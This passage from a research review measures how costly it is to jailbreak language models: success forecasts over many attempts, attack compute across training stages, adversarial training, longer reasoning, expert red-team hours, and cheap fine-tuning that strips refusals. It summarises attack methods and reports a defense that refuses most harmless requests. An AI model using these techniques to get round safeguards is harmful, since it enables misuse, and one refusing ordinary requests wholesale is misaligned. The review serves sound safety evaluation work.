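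Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on the same 159 HarmBench requests in twelve cases, which combined three attacks, two target models and two automated graders. They predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline, which took each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success, had a mean error of 12.04 points. Its predictions were too low because a request with no success in 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, so the baseline predicts no success in 1,000 attempts either. In one case, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, while the baseline predicted 77.2% and the Beta model predicted 89.4%.

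The most accurate version of the method starts from the measured rate at $n$ attempts and uses the Beta fit only for the slope:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, about 40% of the requests still unbroken after a given number of attempts stay unbroken after ten times as many. The success rate therefore rises from 74% at 100 attempts to 89% at 1,000, which agrees with the exact calculation. The mean error also depends on the number of requests, because a small set contains few of the very hard ones. It rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.9 with 40.

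Estimating an elicitation cost requires the opposite calculation, from a target success rate to a number of attempts, which is harder to do accurately. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many would be needed for 95% success in three of their twelve cases. Their predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. The relative errors are larger here because the success rate rises so slowly near the top of the curve. In the worked example, the attack needs about 4,200 attempts for 94% success, 6,600 for 95% and 11,600 for 96%, so a one-point error in the success rate can change the number of attempts needed by more than a third.

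Feng and colleagues could also mislead readers when they write that a small $\alpha$ means success grows rapidly with more attempts and that the budget for a high target can be modest. Their formula implies the opposite, since the remaining requests fall as $N^{-\alpha}$, which declines slowly when $\alpha$ is small.

### Rankings from a single attempt

An attack that outperforms another at one attempt can fall behind it as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the random-alteration attack of Hughes and colleagues and one that used a model trained to write adversarial text. The trained attack did better at one attempt, but the random one had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random attack had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained one on 75%.

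Rankings of target models can reverse for the same reason. Suppose the chance of success per attempt varies across requests on one model, following the Beta distribution from the worked example, and is 5% for every request on another. At one attempt the second model looks almost twice as safe, with 5% success against 9%. At 11 attempts the attack has broken slightly more requests on the second model, and at 100 it has broken 99% of them, compared with 74% on the first. A training method that improves a model's single-attempt score may therefore leave it easier to jailbreak for anyone who tries a dozen times.

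*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. As temperature rose, the average success rate at one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the chance of success varied much more from request to request. The paper also warns against comparing one attack's single-attempt rate with another's rate over many attempts, since the second attack can appear far stronger simply because it had more tries.

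### How hard are the hardest requests?

Forecasts beyond the tested budget depend on requests that have rarely or never succeeded, and researchers disagree about how many of these there are and how hard they are. In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli disputes the power law and models the requests' chances of success as log-normally distributed. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely small values than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps growing with the number of attempts. Biroli measured an exponent that rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

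The Beta and log-normal models can agree closely up to 100 attempts and then diverge. Biroli fitted both to tests with up to 100 altered prompts per request and checked them against a separate run of 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal prediction of the share still resisting was off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta prediction was off by about 1.7 on one and 2 on the other. However, the log-normal fit used 300 responses to each altered prompt, far more data than the 100 attempts per request that Feng and colleagues used. Most of the tests also added random noise to the model's internal encoding of the prompt, which users of a hosted service cannot do. A smaller test with altered text supported the same family of curves.

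Earlier results show a similar tendency. Of the twelve predictions Feng and colleagues made for 1,000 attempts, nine were below the measured rate and two were above it. Hughes and colleagues also found that their forecasts were too low for models on which the attack eventually did well. We would expect both patterns if the exponent grows with the number of attempts. If it does, a Beta fit to a short test will overstate how many attempts are needed to reach a high success rate, and a developer who relies on it will think the model is safer than it is.

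Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a still faster decline. They studied attacks that insert adversarial text into the prompt and proposed

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \sim C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

The exponential factor appears when even the hardest request has some minimum chance of succeeding on each attempt. If every request has at least a 1% chance, at most 0.004% of requests are expected to fail on all 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw this faster decline in the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under attack, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

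Biroli offers another explanation for such an exponential decline. Any test set is finite, so at some budget only its hardest request remains, and from there the curve must fall exponentially whatever the wider population looks like. When Biroli recalculated the curve with larger subsets of the 400 test requests, the exponential part began at larger budgets, as we would expect if this explanation is right. The check used Biroli's own data, so it doesn't rule out a real minimum chance under the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues studied. Repeating the check on their data would help settle this.

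The grader can create the same effect. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, every request appears to have at least a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the hardest requests seem to disappear. After 100 attempts, such a grader will record at least one false success on 63% of the requests that the attack never broke. In Biroli's data on one Qwen model, a lenient grader counted each of the 400 requests as broken in at least 90 of 10,000 attempts. A stricter grader found five requests that were never broken, and requiring both graders to agree raised that number to 39.

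A third possibility is that some requests cannot be broken by repetition. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests to models with an added self-check defense. On three of the models, the attack succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests. They tried to represent the unbroken requests with a zero-inflated Beta distribution, in which a fraction $p_0$ of requests has no chance of success and the chances for the rest follow a Beta distribution. Under this distribution, the success rate can never exceed $1-p_0$, however many attempts the attacker makes.

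The fit failed to match the data it was meant to describe, giving 55%, 19% and 9% success at 100 attempts, well below the measured rates. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts, at 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, were also lower than what the attack had already achieved with 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. They attribute the failure to two groups of breakable requests, one where nearly every attempt succeeded and another where attempts rarely did, which a single Beta distribution cannot represent. This was not a direct test of Feng and colleagues' method, because Zhang and colleagues used a simpler fitting method and did not start the forecast from the measured rate.

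The unbroken requests alone would not disprove a Beta distribution. In the worked example, 26% of requests survive 100 attempts even though every request has a nonzero chance of being broken. A request with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being broken on each attempt survives 100 attempts about 90% of the time. An evaluator who sees 100 failures therefore can't tell whether a request is impossible to break or needs another thousand attempts, and the number of attempts needed to reach a high success rate depends on which is true. If the test stops at 100 attempts, that number is censored, meaning it is known only to be greater than 100.

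### What training would have to change

Training can lower the average chance that an attempt succeeds, change how much that chance varies across requests, or make the hardest requests harder. Each affects the cost of eliciting the behavior differently. The table below shows calculated, not measured, results for several such changes to the worked example.

| Change | ASR at one attempt | Attempts for 50% | Attempts for 95% |
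|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 18 | 6,600 |
| Halve every request's chance | 4.5% | about 35 | about 13,000 |
| Lower all chances above 10% to 10% | 4.8% | 21 | 6,600 |
| Same average, wider spread ($\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=2$) | 9.1% | 51 | about 5 million |
| Make a random 10% of requests unbreakable | 8.2% | 25 | never reached |

Halving every request's chance of success per attempt roughly doubles the number of attempts needed to reach each threshold. Lowering only the high chances looks almost as good in a single-attempt test, but it adds only three attempts to the number needed for 50% success and has no noticeable effect on the number needed for 95%. An attacker with 100 attempts would succeed on those requests anyway. A developer who trains mainly on the requests that a model answers most readily could therefore report a large improvement that disappears when attackers make repeated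 attempts.

Widening the spread has the reverse effect. The single-attempt score stays the same, but the number of attempts needed for 95% success rises several hundredfold. Biroli similarly concludes from the log-normal model that a wider spread makes a language model safer against many attempts but weaker against few. That weakness can be serious. In the worked example, the wider spread raises the share of requests that succeed more than half the time from 1.6% to 4.2%. Whether the trade-off is good depends on which requests become easy. It would be bad if the model almost always refused minor requests but readily answered a few dangerous ones.

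Ordinary post-training seems to lower the average chance that an attempt succeeds and widen the spread between requests. Biroli compared the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with its assistant version, using the same strength of attack. The median request's chance per attempt fell from about 49% to 1.2%, while the difference between the median and a request one standard deviation away grew from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of nearly 6. The lenient grader inflates the absolute chances, and the base model faced only 100 of the requests. Even so, the training worked unevenly, which the drop in the median does not show. By the same fit, attempts on the assistant succeeded about 7% of the time for a request one standard deviation easier than the median, and about 0.2% of the time for one equally far on the hard side.

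## Which training makes prompt attacks more expensive?

Developers usually post-train a model in several stages and release the final version, which isn't always the hardest to jailbreak. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version after each stage. The version produced by supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, resisted all three attacks best. Later stages reversed part of that gain.

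The full study covers ten open-weight models from three families. It uses 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar collection, with at most ten attack steps per request and ten repetitions of each test. It includes the template attack, the gradient-based attack, and a rewriting attack. The gradient-based attack needs the target's weights to improve a string of text added to the request. In the rewriting attack, a second language model rephrases the request after each failure.

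For a target with $N$ weights, one step of the gradient-based attack, including the judge, costs

$$c = 2N\,(K L_p + L_a) + 2N_J L_J$$

where $L_p$ and $L_a$ are the lengths of the prompt and the answer in tokens, $N_J$ is the size of the judge and $L_J$ the length of the text it reads. $K$ is about 130 and counts the passes over the prompt that the search for a better string takes. The template attack has no such search, so $K$ is zero. The rewriting attack has none either, but adds the cost of running a 7-billion-weight attacker model. With a 100-token prompt and a 250-token answer, the search alone takes about 50 times as much computation as the answer.

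The table shows the compute needed per request to reach 50% success on HarmBench for Tulu 3, in TFLOPs (trillions of operations). The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

| Tulu 3 version | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| After preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
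| After the last reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

An attacker who can choose among the three attacks would use the template attack on every version. Supervised fine-tuning raised the compute that attack needs almost sixfold, from 9 to 52 TFLOPs, and the two later stages together halved it. The finished model still takes nearly three times as much compute to attack as the base model.

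The drop after supervised fine-tuning is well supported, since it appears under all three attacks and on both sets of requests. Tulu 3's developers had also noticed a decline in safety after the same two stages. The difference between the last two versions depends on the attack. Under the template attack, the final stage clearly made the model easier to break. Under the gradient-based attack, the error ranges for 521 and 504 overlap, and on JailbreakBench the order is reversed, at 483 and 494.

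Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference training fits a fixed set of comparisons that includes few adversarial prompts. They also suggest that the last stage may make careful refusals a lower priority, because it rewards answers that a program can check as right or wrong. They did not test either explanation. They did not measure how often each version refuses harmless requests, so some of the supervised version's resistance may come from refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for excessive refusal by scoring models on harmful and harmless requests together.

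### One model, several costs

Safety training can raise the cost of one attack and lower the cost of another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the same model after reinforcement learning for safety. The units are the same as in the previous table.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | not reached (36%) | 189.0 (67%) |
| Rewriting | 31.3 (98%) | 44.8 (75%) |
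| Template | 21.2 (86%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The safety training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language. It raised the cost of the two attacks that resemble those prompts, but the gradient-based attack, which produces odd strings of tokens, became almost twice as successful. The same pattern appeared on JailbreakBench. The researchers attribute it to the mismatch between the training prompts and the gradient-based attack. That would explain why the training didn't help against this attack, but not why the model became more vulnerable to it.

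A single number for each model hides the differences between attacks. The gradient-based attack alone would suggest that safety training had backfired, while the cost of the rewriting attack rose by 43%. The minimum cost over the three attacks rose by 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5, but it doesn't measure the attacker's cost when a defense blocks known templates and leaves only the other two attacks.

The computation an attack needs also differs by subject. With the template attack, reaching 50% success on the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation for harassment, the hardest of HarmBench's six categories, as for cybercrime, the easiest. For cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the attack gained more success per unit of computation on the safety-trained model than on the original. An average over all requests therefore depends on how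 many of each kind the test includes. Ehghaghi and colleagues think uneven training data may be the cause, since some safety datasets cover certain kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others.

### How far the compute figures can be trusted

Ten steps is a short test for a gradient-based attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) ran the same type of attack on classifiers for up to 128 steps, and its success rate kept rising smoothly with computation. "Not reached" for the supervised version of Tulu 3 is therefore a censored result, and the attack had already succeeded on 31% of requests within the ten steps. The results also depend heavily on the 50% threshold. The template attack only just reached it on the same version, so with a threshold of 55% its cost would also have been "not reached".

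All ten models have 8 billion weights or fewer, and none of the attacks was adapted to a particular defense. A single automated judge, an 8-billion-weight Llama model, scored the results. It was shown the attacker's latest prompt instead of the original request, which is a problem for the rewriting attack because repeated rewriting can change the subject. In one example that the paper presents as a success, the original request was about downloading pirated files undetected, but the final answer explained how to share open-source software. If the judge often made this mistake, the rewriting attack is weaker and its cost is higher than reported.

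The absolute numbers don't match the published formula either. At the stated length of about 2,000 tokens, each use of the judge would take 32 TFLOPs, but the paper reports totals as low as 8 TFLOPs for an entire attack. The judge's input was cut to 2,500 characters plus instructions, so the stated length may have been in characters. One gradient step on an 8-billion-weight model should take over 200 TFLOPs, more than three times the reported total of 59 TFLOPs for the base model. Comparisons between models of the same size under the same attack are more reliable than the totals, since an accounting error would probably affect both models similarly.

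### Does size raise the cost?

Larger models take more computation to attack, but much of the increase arises because each pass through a larger model takes more FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The gradient-based attack took 20, 174 and 400 TFLOPs respectively, a 20-fold increase. The template attack increased only from 8 TFLOPs on the smallest model to 23 on the largest, where it still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten steps.

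Running a model with 14 times as many weights takes 14 times as many operations, so attacking it would take more compute even if the attack succeeded after the same number of steps. By the formula above, one gradient step takes 5 to 14 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, depending on how much compute the judge adds. The rest of the twentyfold increase comes from extra steps. The larger models did resist this attack better, since its success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 81% to 73%.

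*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) counts rounds of optimization instead, which leaves out the extra computation each round takes on a larger model. Its attack broke all 40 open-weight models tested, which had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, in about 14 rounds on average. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose from 2 rounds for the smallest model to 56 for the largest. If the computation per round is proportional to model size, breaking the largest took about 1,800 times as much computation as breaking the smallest. But GPT-OSS-20B took the most rounds of any model, 65, even though it is smaller than the largest Qwen2.5 model.

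These models had all had safety training, so the results don't show the effect of size alone. Howe and colleagues tested that effect by building text classifiers from language models with 7.6 million to 12 billion weights and no safety training. On movie reviews, the gradient-based attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool, and on a task about word length, size made no difference. Among the safety-trained chat models they tested, larger ones consistently resisted attacks better. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example.

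How hard a model is to attack also depends on the attacker's ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A test that always uses the same attacker model, like the rewriting attack above, will therefore tend to make newer and stronger targets look harder to break. Part of that advantage may disappear when attackers get better models.

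Across commercial systems, the link between capability and robustness is weak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their robustness to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The trend was slightly positive, as Davies points out, but far too small to account for the largest improvements in robustness the institute has seen.

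### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model, adds the attacked examples to the training data with the right responses, and repeats the process on the improved model. Howe and colleagues did this with their classifiers. On several tasks, five rounds cut the gradient-based attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. On spam detection, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. That training used 0.001% of the pretraining computation.

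This protection carries over less well to attacks that differ more from the one used in training. Training against the gradient-based attack also protected the models against a weaker search method. Larger models kept most of their protection when the adversarial text was 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, and smaller models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the text was at the beginning.

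They also asked who gains when both sides spend more. If the defender spends $D$ on adversarial training, the attack computation $A$ needed to keep a 2% success rate grew roughly as

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender would have to quadruple its spending to double the attacker's cost. In this sense, the attacker had the advantage at every model size tested. Larger models had a higher attack cost for the same spending on defense, so the advantage could shift to the defender if that trend continues well beyond the tested sizes.

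The formula compares growth rates, not totals. It covers only attacks that optimize a separate string for each prompt, not universal jailbreaks. Most of the evidence is about classifiers, where an attack only has to produce a wrong label, not a useful harmful answer.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer, which adds compute to every answer instead of to training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model against the attacks.

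Longer reasoning worked well as a defense when the rule was clear. In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to change the answer. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden on a web page. In a few cases, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

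For harmful requests, though, a second model rewrote each request after a failure, for up to 25 attempts. It succeeded within a few, no matter how long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. The attacker usually removed the signs of bad intent from the request, and a general answer still counted as a success even though it no longer clearly broke the model's rules. On a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, longer reasoning did make the models safer.

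Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful jailbreak at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. If the attempts were independent, the standard errors would be about 2.3 at the lowest level and 4.9 at the highest, so the increase is probably real but its size is uncertain. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

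Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in open-weight models. As they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, while Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit. They also graded the reasoning itself, which anyone who runs an open-weight model can read. By that measure, longer reasoning made the models 20 to 40 percentage points less robust to harmful requests, because harmful content had more chances to appear.

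Reasoning may work best when added to other training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for instance after adversarial training. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a test of 15 models, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on the commercial model Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower with reasoning turned on. This comparison covers only one model, and we can't tell whether longer reasoning caused the whole drop.

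### Expert hours

For hosted systems, testers often report how long a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public, while the second took over 7 hours and required a new attack.

The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time somebody else spent discovering the vulnerability. Compute counts also leave out this earlier work. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that an attacker who looks up ready-made jailbreaks would appear to use no computation. Leaving out discovery is reasonable when measuring the effort a misuser needs today, but it makes the first system's safeguards look weaker than they were before the attack became known.

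Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, gave further figures in late 2025 and called time "a pretty rough metric".

| What differs | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Provider, recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Open-weight models were also 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk. The institute found differences within a single category as well, where some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

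More recent figures suggest that strong protection is no longer limited to biology. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The gaps between providers remain large. In the July 2026 tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, two leading models withstood the attacks, but breaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest subject cost only $24.

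The hours an attack takes can also fall without any change to the system. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an attack that used to take an expert hours of thought may take mostly computation, so the hours have to be measured again.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards of models from November 2026. For help with chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. We can't convert these rates into hours, or even into a reliable number of attempts.

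### Training or filters?

All these hours include the effect of any separate models that screen requests and answers. The UK AI Security Institute credits the recent gains to safety training such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks, but it does not say how much each contributed. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran open-weight models without external filters, so their costs reflect training alone.

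The same model took 10 minutes to jailbreak for most harmful requests and 5 hours for biological misuse. General refusal training applies to both, so most of the 5 hours must come from measures aimed at biology. Davies gives separate classifiers and additional training as examples of such measures, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the extra time is due to training.

Filters and refusal training also multiply each other's effect, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Suppose an attempt gets past the model's own refusal 5% of the time, and a filter misses the harmful answer 2% of the time. If the two are independent, 0.1% of attempts succeed, so the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average, compared with 20 without the filter or 50 without the refusal training. In practice they may not be independent. The institute notes that a capable model can understand a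 language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read, and an attacker who uses it gets around the filter with little extra effort.

Repairs after release also complicate the comparison. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic redeployed the model on July 1 after dealing with the jailbreak. A cost measured in June may not apply to the July version, even though both have the same name.

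The cleanest test would be to attack the same weights with and without the external safeguards. Anthropic offers a pair close to this. According to the newsletter, Claude Mythos, which is available only to trusted organizations, is Fable 5 without safeguards. If one team spent equal time attacking each, the difference in results would show how much the safeguards add, provided both versions had the same refusal training.

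Only the safeguards trained into an open-weight model can make attacks harder, because whoever runs the model can switch off its filters. The institute reports that basic techniques can also remove the trained refusals with few resources.

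## How little fine-tuning undoes ordinary refusal training?

Developers often teach refusal with tens of thousands of examples or more, but someone who can fine-tune the model can usually undo that training with ten to a few hundred. Three groups published measurements of this in October 2023, using chat models popular at the time.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the most harmful grade.

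| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The run with ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. On the Llama model it took five fine-tuning steps, because each step covered all ten examples and training made five passes through them. At ten examples per step and five passes, 50 examples took 25 steps. The attack therefore needed at most 5 steps to reach a 50% threshold on the Llama model and at most 25 to reach 80%. No run on that model reached 90%.

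*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organizations, using 100 harmful examples and about an hour on one GPU. It then tested them on 200 requests about subjects that the examples didn't cover. The original models had answered between 0% and 25.5% of these requests, and the fine-tuned ones answered at least 98%. Meta had trained one of the models, Llama 2 Chat 13B, with about 100,000 safety examples, but it answered 93% of the requests after fine-tuning on 50 harmful examples and 99.5% after 100.

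The fine-tuned 13B model averaged 55.1 on six tests of general ability, compared with 55.8 before, so requiring the model to stay useful would hardly have increased the fine-tuning needed. It also answered 98.5% of the same requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French, although all the training examples were in English. A hundred English examples could not have taught the model to do all of this, so it must already have had most of the ability.

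Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that the method also worked on a much larger model. They spent less than $200 on generating the training examples and renting a single GPU. Fine-tuning cut the model's refusal rate on 783 harmful requests from 95% to 0.6%, while its scores on two general tests rose by about a point. The refusal rates don't measure how useful the answers were.

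By July 2024 the price had dropped again. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 for under $0.50 in the 8-billion-weight version and under $2.50 in the 70-billion-weight version. These prices cover only computing time, so the fall from $200 is partly a difference in accounting. The alteration fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can download and add to their own copies of the model without paying for the fine-tuning again.

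### Newer models and a budget curve

Later models were not clearly harder to alter. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all refusals from two 8-billion-weight open models with as few as 10 harmful examples. They also succeeded on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for about $50 per fine-tuning job. In several cases, the newer model seemed more vulnerable than the older one.

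Most of these studies tested only a few amounts of fine-tuning. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) gives a fuller curve for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers added one of several kinds of safety training to Meta's finished chat model, then fine-tuned each version on harmful examples and measured attack success every 20 steps. Their own method, also called HARC, links the model's internal recognition of harm to its refusals. Of the other methods, circuit breaking disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, and representation bending pushes that activity away from its original pattern. The harmfulness scores in the table are averages over four jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

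| Added training | Harmfulness under jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused | Harmful examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 11% | not applicable |
| Ordinary supervised safety tuning | 0.16 | 24% | about 160 |
| HARC | 0.09 | 4% | about 160 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.12 | 11% | about 400, partially |
| Representation bending | 0.08 | 88% | attack never succeeded |

HARC protected better against jailbreaks than circuit breaking did, but circuit breaking took about two and a half times as many fine-tuning examples to undo. That difference is real, though it doesn't matter to a misuser who has 500 examples. How well a method resists prompt attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists fine-tuning.

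Representation bending kept attack success at zero throughout, but only because the model refused nearly everything, including 88% of the harmless requests in one test and 81% in another. If the definition of cost includes a minimum level of general usefulness, this model falls below any reasonable minimum before the attack begins. Judged by attack success rate alone, it would rank as the most durable of the group.

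Chua and colleagues suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the model's internal activity. But ordinary supervised tuning has no such restriction and lasted no longer in their comparison, which weakens this explanation. The curve comes from one model and one set of harmful examples. It shows how long each kind of protection added on top of Meta's refusal training lasted, and removing Meta's training as well may take a different amount of fine-tuning.

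### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their two models for one pass over Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure to 19.7%, but 1,000 examples did no better.

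Some later studies found much more damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The damage was similar whether they used the examples whose updates conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least or a random selection, although other researchers had blamed a few unusual examples with conflicting updates. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that jailbreak success on audio models rose from single digits to as high as 87% after fine-tuning on harmless recordings selected for their similarity to harmful ones.

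In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reported an even sharper contrast between two versions of one model. The researchers removed the refusals from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then made it safe again by a different method, training it until probes no longer detected harmful content in its internal activity. They refitted the probes as the model changed, because a model trained against fixed probes soon stopped triggering them but stayed harmful.

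The table compares the most resistant version with the original Llama model on 40 harmful requests. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both whether the model complied and how useful its answer was.

| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Probe-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Attacker supplies the first words of the answer | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | 0.76 | 0.17 |
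| 75 steps on harmless conversations | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 75 steps, one conversation in five harmful | 0.86 | 0.66 |

After 75 steps of fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone, the probe-trained version lost its safety, while the original hardly changed. The researchers ran this test on four probe-trained versions, and all four failed. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable, since the probe-trained version's score on plain requests ranged from 0.05 to 0.13 across rounds of grading. The safety may have collapsed because it came from a small low-rank correction (LoRA) that further fine-tuning easily overrode, but the researchers did not test this.

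The original Llama model's resistance to harmless data seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' result, but the experiments differed in two important ways. Guo and colleagues added the safety training themselves, partly with a set of about 10,000 examples, while Meta's refusal training was probably far more extensive. The harmless fine-tuning in the probe experiment also used LoRA, which Guo and colleagues found reduces the early loss of refusals, though less so as the amount of data grows. Varying one at a time would show which matters more. Neither Meta's training nor LoRA helped much against deliberate misuse, as the original Llama model scored 0.86 once 80 of the 400 conversations were harmful.

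### Refusal in the first few words

One explanation for the low cost is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Each token depends on those before it, so if $o$ is the opening of an answer and $r$ the rest, the probability of the whole answer to request $x$ is

$$p(o, r \mid x) = p(o \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, o)$$

Qi et al. (2025) argued that safety training can be concentrated in the first few tokens. It then lowers $p(o \mid x)$, the probability of a compliant opening, but leaves $p(r \mid x, o)$, the probability of the rest of the answer given that opening, much as it was. If a model begins to comply with 0.1% of harmful requests and finishes 90% of the answers it begins, it gives a full harmful answer to 0.09% of requests. If fine-tuning raises the rate of compliant openings to 80% and changes nothing after the opening, the model gives a full harmful answer to 72% of requests.

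The original Llama model fits this description well. When the attacker supplied the opening of its answer, its score rose from 0.09 to 0.59, not far below the 0.72 of the version without refusals. Guo and colleagues tried the reverse on models that had lost their refusals. Making each answer start with a fixed refusal phrase cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights.

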